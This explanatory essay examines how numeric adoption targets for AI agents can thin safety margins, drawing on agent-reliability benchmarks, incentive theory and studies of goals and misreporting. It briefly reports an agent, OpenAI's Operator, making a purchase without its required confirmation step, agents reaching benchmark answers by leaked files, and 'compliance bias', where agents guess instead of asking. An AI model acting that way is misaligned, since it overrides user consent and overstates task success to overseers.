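# How Numeric Adoption Targets Affect Safety Margins When AI Agents Are Deployed

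## Adoption targets, agents and safety margins

An adoption target is a stated number for how many people, firms or tasks should use a technology by a given date. Governments and companies now set such targets for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and changing things such as files, code or accounts. Under China's "AI+" plan of August 2025, the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents is to pass 70% by 2027, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, which cites the Financial Times. The question is whether such targets lead organisations to deploy agents before anyone has established that the agents are reliable, and if so, how.

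How a numeric adoption target affects safety margins depends on how much pressure the people deploying agents are under to meet it, and on how large their margins were to begin with.

### How much force a number carries

A percentage in a plan may be a forecast, an aspiration, a tracked goal or a quota. A forecast is what somebody expects to happen, and it obliges nobody. An aspiration is a level the organisation would like to reach but does not measure progress towards. With a tracked goal, an office collects the figures and a manager looks at them. A target becomes a quota once a bonus, a promotion or a poor review for an individual person or office depends on the figure.

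Companies often write tracked goals as OKRs (objectives and key results), which tie each goal to numbers that managers check every quarter or year. An OKR becomes a quota when pay or promotion depends on the score, and employees may act as if it does regardless of the official policy.

It is unclear from the wording whether China's target is a commitment or a forecast. CSET's translation says the penetration rate "will exceed 70%", while the English report on the Chinese government's website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), says it is "expected to" pass that level. It is also unclear what the 70% is a share of. A penetration rate is the share of a population, an industry or a set of devices that counts as using a technology, and the United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, found no guidance on how China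 will measure it. For example, a phone that ships with an assistant its owner never opens might or might not count. A loose definition may even protect safety, because it lets officials reach the number with deployments that carry no risk. Doing so would be gaming the target, which means raising the measured number without the benefit it stands for.

Amazon's figure was at least a tracked goal, since employees described close monitoring of adoption. The company has since changed its message. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told engineers that the outcome matters most, not which tools they use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported the same guidance. Tokenmaxxing means running AI tools to raise one's recorded usage, which is counted in tokens, the units of text a model processes. According to EconoTimes'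 *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), adoption can still be a useful signal under the new guidance, but making it a target may add cost or complexity.

### Why an agent's failure differs from a wrong answer

Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can write and run code, manage files and finish tasks that span several applications, with less human oversight along the way (Anthropic, *Trustworthy agents in practice*). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts two incidents that show the difference. In 2024 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that gave illegal advice, and gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. A business owner still had to believe an answer and act on it before it caused harm. In 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator,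 a web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a $31.43 order from Instacart without the confirmation that OpenAI's own safeguard required before any purchase, so the columnist had no chance to reject it first.

Errors also compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly about 82% of the time (0.99^20), assuming that steps fail independently and that one bad step spoils the task. Real agents sometimes catch and fix their mistakes, which raises the success rate. They can also build ten more steps on an early misreading, which still counts as one failed task in this calculation but takes much more work to fix.

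Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available evidence on how often agents take irreversible actions. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as running a command or sending a message, from customers who build on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. A typical example is an email to a customer. Of all the calls sampled, about 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

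These figures are reassuring, with caveats. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls. Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations, or whether customers had people review the results later. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to reverse. A sample dominated by hospital scheduling or payments might produce quite different figures.

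### The safety margin

A deployment's safety margin is how far its reliability and containment exceed the minimum it needs, given the harm a failure would do. Reliability here means how consistently and predictably an agent does a task correctly, and how little damage it does when it fails. The margin has three parts: tested reliability above what the task needs, containment of the failures that still happen, and enough time to test both.

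How much reliability a task needs follows from a short calculation. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, write the net value of giving a task to an AI system as the expected gain from success, minus the expected loss from failure, minus the costs of time and of switching between applications. Leave out the time and switching costs, call the probability of success p, the gain from a success v and the loss from a failure C, and the value of a task is:

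p × v − (1 − p) × C

Setting this to zero gives the break-even reliability, p* = C/(v + C). An agent with reliability below p* loses value on the average task.

Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure costs 99, which is about right for a refund agent that saves a clerk a few minutes but occasionally pays a large sum to the wrong person. The break-even success rate p* is then 99/100, or 0.99. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step completes a 20-step task correctly about 98% of the time. That is only about one percentage point below p*, but the average task loses 0.98, nearly as much as a success is worth.

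The table gives the same calculation for less and more expensive failures. The last column gives the number of failure-free test runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent is above break-even.

| Loss from a failure (a success is worth 1) | Break-even reliability p* | Reliability needed at each of 20 steps | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.9948 | 29 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.9995 | 299 |
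| 999 | 0.999 | 0.99995 | 2,995 |

Containment reduces C or the chance that a failure takes effect. Narrow permissions cap the damage, because an agent that cannot issue refunds above $50 cannot lose $5,000 on a single refund. With an undo function, a failure causes a delay instead of a loss. A second person's approval stops some failures before they take effect. If the approver catches nine failures in ten and a caught failure causes no loss, the effective loss drops from 99 to 9.9, and p* drops to about 0.91. The agent that finished 98% of its tasks correctly and lost an average of 0.98 per task now gains about 0.78, although the agent itself hasn't changed. An organisation can likewise wipe out its margin just by dropping the approval step.

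Approval takes people's time, which the formula leaves out. Supervising every action also gets harder as tasks grow. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and gave as one likely reason that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as steps multiply. In Claude Code, its coding agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, and it may be a good way to supervise a coding agent, but stepping in after an irreversible action does not contain its effects.

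The safety margin should include time for testing because it takes many runs to show that an agent is reliable. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still complete 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, which is where the figure of roughly 300 runs comes from. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 473 runs. Even an agent that fails only once in 200 tasks, half the 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A team that wants to show that such an agent is good enough should plan for many more runs than the table lists, or accept that it will probably hold back a sound agent.

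Computers can do runs in parallel, but long tasks still take a lot of running time. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks, the leading entry logged almost 157 hours. The human work is harder to do in parallel. Someone has to judge whether each result was right, find out why the failures happened and fix them. After a fix or a new model version, the count of runs starts again because the earlier runs tested a different system. A release gate is a check that a system must pass before launch or before it gets more permissions. An organisation that has one has decided in advance to spend this time, but it may cut that time to meet a deadline.

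### How reliable agents are now

A success rate alone cannot settle whether a deployment has a margin. Picture two agents that each get 90% of tasks right. One always fails on the same identifiable tenth, so its owner can send those tasks to a person and let the agent do the rest. The other fails on a different tenth each time, and its owner can do nothing of the sort. This is the starting point of the February 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, of Princeton University, who borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of dangerous machinery. They split reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics:

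- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar path and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates the tasks it got right from those it got wrong.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule of the task and how bad the violation is.

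The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent did every task five times, with the model's randomness set as low as the provider allowed. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, altered data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. A language model judged the safety violations.

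In the first version, which covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accuracy had climbed steadily over 18 months of releases but reliability had improved only modestly. The final version covers 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to the team's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, all the new models were clearly more accurate. Their reliability rose a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

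Agents handle broken tools well but can fail when an instruction is rephrased. They tend to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents' confidence now matches their average success rate much better than it used to, but on GAIA they have not improved at identifying which of their answers are wrong, and some recent models are worse at it. Deployments that rely on an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person depend on that ability.

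The safety results are much better, but the headline finding doesn't reflect them because the overall reliability score excludes safety. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a safety score of 0.55 on τ-bench for that early model, which broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists safety scores of 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.96 on the other. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation, but if failures have become milder, C has fallen and the margin has grown.

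The slow rise of the overall score needs careful interpretation because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so weak models start high. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than two agents that are about four times as accurate. The February version also calculated this metric incorrectly, giving zero to any task without five identical outcomes. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so four successes in five score 0.36 and three in five score 0.04. *New Paper*, the plain-language summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which comes from the faulty version. The tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers also closed several routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers, including copies of the answer file online. The main finding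 held after these corrections, which counts in its favour.

It still rests on two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up, and the tracker doesn't include today's leading models. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They also accept that very high accuracy would remove the problem, and put the level needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. Under the break-even formula, those levels correspond to tasks where a failure loses about 1,000 to 100,000 times what a success gains.

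Current agents fall far short of that on hard tasks. The best accuracy on the Princeton tracker, 80%, breaks even only if a failure loses no more than four times what a success gains. On Snorkel AI's longer tasks, a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, leads with a pass rate of 45.9%. Benchmark designers pick difficult tasks, so agents may do far better on a company's routine work, but the company has to run its own tests to learn how much better. These rates can be good enough where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, as with most coding assistants, and Rabanser and colleagues credit that review for the wide adoption of such tools. They would not accept the same agent working unattended if it failed unpredictably on one task in ten.

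## Why a numeric target could thin a safety margin

The same people usually test an agent and roll it out, and they do both in the same weeks. When management sets both a usage target and a deadline, it also sets how much time is left for testing, often without meaning to.

### Ten weeks to test and roll out

In an invented example, a team has ten weeks before management counts its agent's usage. The agent initially fails on 8% of tasks. Each week of testing halves that rate, and each week of rollout adds 10 percentage points of usage. At full usage the agent would handle 1,000 tasks a week.

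Reaching the 80% usage target takes eight weeks of rollout. The remaining two weeks go to testing, which brings the failure rate down to 2%. The agent then handles 800 tasks a week and fails on 16 of them. A team that split its time evenly between rollout and testing would reach 50% usage, but its agent would fail on 0.25% of tasks, or 1.25 a week.

If a success is worth 1 and a failure loses C, as in the break-even formula, the target yields 784 − 16C a week and the even split yields 498.75 − 1.25C. The target is better when C is below about 19.3. The table also includes a plan with three weeks of testing.

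| Weeks of testing | Usage | Failures a week | Weekly value, C = 9 | Weekly value, C = 19 | Weekly value, C = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 16 | 640 | 480 | −800 |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 630 | 560 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.25 | 488 | 475 | 375 |

If each failure loses 9, no other whole-week plan beats the 80% target. At 19, the target and the even split do about equally well, but the plan with three weeks of testing beats both. At 99, the figure for the refund agent, meeting the target loses 800 a week. Whether 80% is a good target therefore depends on the loss per failure, which the target doesn't take into account.

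The deadline reduces the safety margin as much as the percentage does. With 13 weeks instead of ten, the team could reach 80% usage and still test for five weeks, and the agent would fail only twice a week.

A sensible team with C at 99 would refuse the target or miss it on purpose. The theories below are possible explanations for why a team might do neither.

### Rewarding the measured task

In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr wrote about the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B, and urged organisations to reward the behaviour they want. His argument assumes that people respond to rewards and that the organisation rewards something other than what it wants. A company that hopes for useful, safe agents but rewards usage fits this description. But pay is only one influence on what people do. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later accounting research for assuming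 that measurement and reward are enough to produce the behaviour an employer wants. Engineers may keep testing out of professional pride even when nobody pays them for it. They may also feel strong pressure from a usage chart that their boss looks at every Monday, even without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned the idea into a model. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. Paying for the measured task makes the worker do more of it, but may also pull effort away from the other. If the measurement is exact, the best reward for a unit of measured work is:

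value of more measured work − k × value of more unmeasured work

Here k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If an extra day of rollout displaces a full day of testing, and a day of testing is worth more than a day of rollout, the formula gives a negative reward for rollout, which in practice means no reward. This is true even though rollout is valuable and easy to measure.

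Their strongest result concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and finds both tasks equally tiring. Under a fixed wage, the contractor will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. The best contract has no bonus for speed, because even a small one would lead the contractor to put all the effort into speed.

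That extreme case depends on its premises. If the company measures failure rates as carefully as usage, it can reward both. If separate teams do the testing and the rollout, rewarding rollout takes no hours from testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of split, with easily measured tasks given to one worker and the rest to another. k can also be negative, which happens when doing one task makes the other easier, and the employer should then reward the measured task more strongly. This would apply to a team that learns how to test an agent by using it every day.

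The cited evidence comes from pay arrangements. When individual sales were hard to measure, for example, makers of electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives on commission. This fits the theory, but it concerns firms that chose their incentives sensibly, so we can't use it to estimate how much harm follows when a firm chooses badly.

An all-or-nothing bonus puts further pressure on testing. The economists Kuhn and Yu note that lump-sum bonuses for reaching a set level of output are common, despite well-known drawbacks. Suppose illness costs the team in the example one of its ten weeks. If its bonus rises in proportion to usage, the team can give up a week of rollout and lose an eighth of the bonus. If the whole bonus depends on reaching 80%, the team must take the week from testing or get nothing. If it cuts testing, it launches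 an agent that fails on 4% of tasks, which means 32 failures a week instead of 16. The pressure is greatest on teams just short of the target as the deadline approaches, and absent for teams that have already reached it or cannot reach it.

In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) argues that tying pay to targets also corrupts how the targets are set, because superiors and subordinates both lie when negotiating them. A team that expects management to cut its estimate will ask for six weeks of testing when it needs four. Once management learns to discount such requests, it discounts honest ones too.

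### When usage stops tracking benefit

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions of the time. Before a company sets a usage target, heavy use of a tool is decent evidence that the tool helps, because people who find it useless stop using it. Once there is a target, they have a reason to keep using it anyway.

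Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can come apart from a goal, and adoption figures are open to all of them:

- Regressional: a high score is partly noise. The team with the highest usage may have been lucky, or may count usage oddly.
- Extremal: a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Use that helped at 30% may not help at 80%.
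- Causal: the manager changes the measure without changing the goal, for instance by switching the agent on by default.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own push the measure up. Tokenmaxxing is an example.

The extremal kind is probably the most dangerous for a safety margin. People tend to give an agent the tasks they have seen it handle, so getting from 30% to 80% means handing over tasks they had withheld, often for a good reason. Tokenmaxxing mostly wastes money. It becomes a safety problem only if the pointless runs can change something that matters, such as a live database.

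The psychologist Donald Campbell predicted that when people use a number to make decisions, the number becomes less trustworthy and the activity it measures gets worse. This is known as Campbell's law. For example, when police departments are judged by the share of crimes they solve, officers can distort the statistic by not recording a complaint until they have solved it. They can also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which he may not have committed, which undermines justice as well as the statistic. A company worried about safety should care more about the second effect, because a skipped test can hurt a customer, while an inflated usage figure misleads the board.

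Both laws apply only when people are under pressure to improve the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant link the size of the effect to how hard people optimise the measure, so a forecast that nobody tracks should do little harm.

### Drift towards the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how a safety margin can shrink without anyone deciding to shrink it. Rasmussen pictured everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, excessive workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and staff push it away from excessive workload. People constantly try small variations in how they work and keep those that save money or effort. With little to oppose these two pressures, work drifts towards the boundary of unsafe performance.

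Layered safeguards can hide the drift, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose the agent that fails 16 times a week has three independent safeguards, each of which stops 90% of failures. One failure in 1,000 gets through all three, or about one every 14 months. The team then drops one of the three, human approval, to speed up the rollout. Now one failure in 100 gets through, or about one every six weeks. There is still a 53% chance that the first four weeks pass without harm, and if they do, the team may well conclude that approval was unnecessary.

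Each person's safety also depends on what others have done. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, separate departments and firms made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, harbour design and schedules. Each was trying to keep costs down, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen reads court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as showing the same slow migration under cost pressure. He argues that if one mistake had not triggered the accident, another would have later.

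This account is persuasive about those accidents, but they were all chosen because they ended badly, so the sample leaves out organisations that faced the same pressure and kept their margins. Competition and workload are also enough to cause drift without a numeric target. A target adds to the pressure, but how much it adds is an empirical question.

Rasmussen thought that people would adapt to an enlarged safety margin and use it up, and that safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. He wrote that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring a large margin that decays unpredictably. On this view, a team with an ambitious target and an honest, up-to-date count of its failures could be safer than a team with no target and no count.

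### When reviewers get used to warnings

However, visible warnings don't always help. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarises sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. When damage appeared, they analysed it, concluded that a second O-ring would back up the first, and accepted the risk. That decision became the precedent for the next one. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and the engineers took it as confirmation that they understood the problem. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

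She had expected to find misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the official report made NASA's managers look "amoral" and "calculating". In the archives she found that they had followed every launch rule. They could even have launched that afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F, if they had believed the cold morning was unsafe. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers had advised against launching below 53°F.)

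The projected launch rate was part of the cause. NASA had won support for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would largely pay for itself at that rate, so the program's funding came to depend on keeping to the schedule. After the fourth flight, officials declared the shuttle "operational", which made further developmental testing impossible. As long as the existing data indicated that the boosters were safe, engineers could not interrupt the schedule to find out why the seals were eroding. The schedule had in effect shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who wanted to stop, and an engineer's unease did not count as evidence.

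The same could happen when an AI company decides whether to release an agent. Suppose the company allows a failure rate of up to 1%, and an agent scores 1.3%. The reviewers let it through because the failures look minor and a human approver catches most of them. They then judge the next version against 1.3%, so the limit has risen without anyone cheating or skipping a step. This process requires ambiguous evidence, a backup that makes each concession seem safe, and a schedule that makes it hard to stop. Removing a bonus wouldn't prevent it, because it can happen without one.

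### What AI adds

Most of these theories would apply just as well to a new forklift. Two arguments from 2026 concern AI in particular.

AI systems can be excellent at one task and wrong on a very similar one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents tasks as points on a line. The system knows the answers at scattered points and fills in between them, so its errors are worst in the middle of long gaps. Users cannot see where the gaps are, and they land in long ones more often than the average gap length suggests. Gans compares this to a bridge with a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing walks 80% of the distance on the long one, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random, the expected error is exactly twice what a gap of average length would imply.

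Gans sets the value of using the system on a task at 1 − (error / tolerance), where tolerance is the user's tolerance for error and is low when stakes are high. Let R be that tolerance divided by the average error users experience. A "blind" user relies on the system for every task without knowing where it is weak. This user gets an average value of 1 − 1/R per task, and so should adopt the system only if R is at least 1. Gans counts company policies of using AI by default as blind adoption.

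When R = 0.75, a manager who reasons from the typical gap will underestimate the error by half and expect a gain of 0.33 per task. Users who cannot see the gaps actually lose 0.33 per task. Users who could see them would hand over only about half of their tasks and, by Gans's formula, gain about 0.26 per task, averaged over all tasks. A target of 80% of tasks would therefore force them to use the system on roughly another 30% of tasks, where it does more harm than good. What a target counts may matter more than how high it is. A target like Amazon's, which counts developers rather than tasks, need not force any harmful use, because each developer can choose which tasks to hand over.

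The problem remains with better AI models. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap and raises R, but the experienced error is still twice the naive estimate. This analysis is purely theoretical, though, and it assumes an ideal case in which users see the gaps perfectly. The Princeton results on GAIA suggest that users can't count on the agents to point out the gaps either.

The second argument is that an agent can be rewarded for guessing when it lacks information. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines compliance bias as the incentive for an agent to proceed when it should stop and ask. Suppose a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", without specifying which Sarah or how much. Asking uses up a turn and may leave the task unfinished, while guessing may earn credit for a completed task. AgentBench, a benchmark that checks the final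 state of a database, gives a lucky guess at a record the same score as a verified choice. Companies that track completion rates and turns per task create the same incentive in live products.

In the break-even formula, a completion metric sets C to zero. The break-even reliability is then also zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than asking a question. A usage target makes this worse if it counts only finished tasks.

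Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also tested a guard that blocks an agent's next action until the agent has the information or permission it needs. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, the guard stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while usability on authorised tasks was 75% to 92%. For payroll, preventing those hazards is worth the lost usability. But a team a few points short of its target would be tempted to loosen a safeguard that gets in the way of legitimate tasks.

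The strength of the bias in current models is less certain, because the safety gains on the Princeton tracker came under much the same completion metrics. An agent that asks about everything saves no time, so too much caution is also a failure, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian accept.

### The case for targets

People may also use too little AI. In Gans's model, a tool that loses money for people who don't know where it works still has value for those who do, at any level of R. But learning where it works takes practice, and people who fear a rare disaster may never start. A target can get them to start.

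Also, the person who spends time learning to use an agent gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to learn an agent's strengths and weaknesses and will save eight hours as a result, so learning isn't worth her while. If her notes would also save five colleagues two hours each, the total saving is 18 hours, and the company should want her to learn. She may still not do it unless somebody rewards her or tells her to. This is a reason to push adoption at the start, when there is most to learn and few people to learn from, but a weak reason for a permanent quota.

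Using an agent also reveals faults that testing misses. A fault that shows up once in 10,000 tasks has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 test runs, but an agent that handles 800 tasks a week will hit it about once every 12 weeks. In the ten-week example, suppose that each week of rollout also cuts the failure rate by a fifth, because users report problems and engineers fix them. The 80% plan then ends with 2.7 failures a week and the even split with 0.4. The target is now the better choice unless a failure costs more than about 131, up from about 19. That is a large change from a modest assumption, and it may be the best argument for targets. The calculation leaves out failures during the rollout, a serious omission if one of them is very expensive.

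A team can learn from use only if people notice failures, report them and have time to fix them. A coding assistant whose suggestions an engineer reviews meets these conditions fairly well, and C is low, so a target for the number of people using it is more likely to do good than harm. Such a target is much less suitable for an agent that issues refunds unattended, because customers who receive too much money may not complain. The fault can then go unreported for months, and losses grow with each week of rollout while the team learns nothing.

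The effect of a target also depends on who controls the testing time. A high target may lead only to a missed deadline if the rollout team can postpone the date or a separate group can refuse to release the agent. But if the people responsible for meeting the target also decide when testing is finished, the safety margin depends on their willingness to miss the target.

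## Experiments and natural experiments on targets and deadlines

Outside AI, researchers have measured what people do when they are about to miss a target. The best-known laboratory test used word puzzles, while other studies used records of drug approvals, workplace injuries, accidental deaths in China and emergency care in England. Some of these come close to natural experiments, in which a rule or date, rather than the researcher, determines which of several comparable people or cases face a pressure. Most of the studies found false reporting or harm. The English study found that a harsh target saved lives, so it is the most useful for working out when targets are dangerous.

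### Misreporting a near miss

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, had 154 students play seven one-minute rounds of a word puzzle, making words from seven letters in each round. The researchers told some students to do their best, gave others a goal of nine words a round, and gave the rest the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. The goal was hard, since nine words was the 90th percentile in a pilot group.

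The students then had dictionaries and at least 25 minutes to mark their own work. They put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so a false claim seemed untraceable. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra round, which let the researchers match the workbooks to the answer sheets.

| Instruction | Students | Made at least one false claim | False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words |
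|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal of nine, no reward | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal of nine, $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Students with a goal tended to make false claims when they had narrowly missed it. Those who overstated in some rounds and admitted a miss in others averaged 7.46 valid words when they overstated and 5.00 when they admitted the miss. The rewarded students paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills, but only one simply took a dollar that his or her own answer sheet didn't justify.

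The goal also somewhat improved actual performance. Rewarded students reached nine words in 24% of rounds, compared with 12% for those told to do their best, but they claimed to have done so in 33%.

The sample is small, and the percentages in the third column represent six, ten and 16 people. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. For a goal without a reward, the p-value on the share of students who made false claims was 0.048, and a two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.10. So there is decent evidence that a rewarded goal causes false claims, but only weak evidence that a goal without a reward does.

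It is also unclear how many of the claims were lies. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that careless students should err in both directions, as the do-your-best group did, while students with goals erred mostly upwards. But a student trying for nine words has a reason to write down a doubtful ninth and not look it up, which falls short of a calculated lie. For a safety margin the difference may not matter much, because a team that decides not to rerun a borderline test is doing something similar.

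In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) went further and argued that managers prescribe goals too often and that goals have systematic side effects. One of their cases was the Ford Pinto. As CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* retells it, management wanted a car under 2,000 pounds and under $2,000, and the designers met those targets partly by putting the fuel tank where a rear-end collision could make it explode.

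Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose research did much to establish that specific, difficult goals raise performance, objected in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009) that the case against goal setting rested on anecdotes. They wrote of the word-puzzle result, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Ordóñez and colleagues quoted the question in their reply, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), and agreed that the finding was not typical. They said this was because most goal-setting experiments are designed in a way that leaves no opportunity to cheat.

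Ordóñez and colleagues also give an anecdote about a market-share target, which is close to an adoption target. In 2002 General Motors had 28.2% of the US market for cars and light trucks and set out to reach 29%. Executives wore pins with the number on them, and the company offered interest-free loans to reach it while losing money on each vehicle. But GM had many other problems, and Ordóñez and colleagues accept that such anecdotes prove nothing about causes.

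Locke and Latham's question about how often goals lead to cheating was fair, and nobody had the data to answer it. *Motivated to disengage*, a later study of goals and ethics, still called research on the ethical effects of goals "nascent". The hundreds of experiments in which nobody could cheat are not evidence that cheating is rare. The two camps' findings are compatible, since a goal can increase both effort and false reports when people mark their own work.

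In 2004 China began giving each province "death ceilings" for several categories of accident, and exceeding one hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found a similar pattern there, with a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category.

Safety work alone could hardly produce such a break. If a province expects 100 accidental deaths in a year, and they happen independently, the actual number will typically differ from that by about ten (the square root of 100). A good safety campaign might lower the average to 90, but it can't reliably deliver 99 deaths instead of 101. Officials could report 99 by editing the figures, but they could also stay under their ceiling honestly, by closing dangerous mines until January if they have nearly reached it by November. Fisman and Wang therefore call the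 break "suggestive" of manipulation.

The ceilings may still have worked. Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, perhaps because the people closest to the mines and roads now had a reason to make them safer. But the incentives may also have given more people a reason to suppress reports of deaths, and data on reported deaths alone can't rule that out.

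### Less scrutiny, more injuries

A false report does no physical harm by itself, so to see whether pressure also reduces safety, researchers need an outcome that shows up later or elsewhere. Drug approval offers one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deadlines for deciding whether to approve new drugs, and an AI agent might face a similar check before release. By 2008 the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress...*.

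Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

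Differences between applications can't easily explain the whole result. Reviewers may approve clean applications early and argue over doubtful ones until time runs out, which would make late approvals riskier with or without a deadline. But the drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline should then have been the most doubtful of all, and the comparison group included them.

The small number of withdrawals is a bigger problem. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.5 figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is compatible with either a slight increase or a very large one. With so few events, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result, and the later dispute was about how drugs were classified. The FDA reanalysed the approvals with its own records and did not confirm the link. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. The finding is best treated as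 a serious warning about an effect of uncertain size.

Even if the study is right, it doesn't show that the deadlines did more harm than good. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so patients got useful drugs more than a year sooner. The study isolates the effect of being close to the deadline. A regulator could keep most of the gain in speed and still give the hardest cases another two months.

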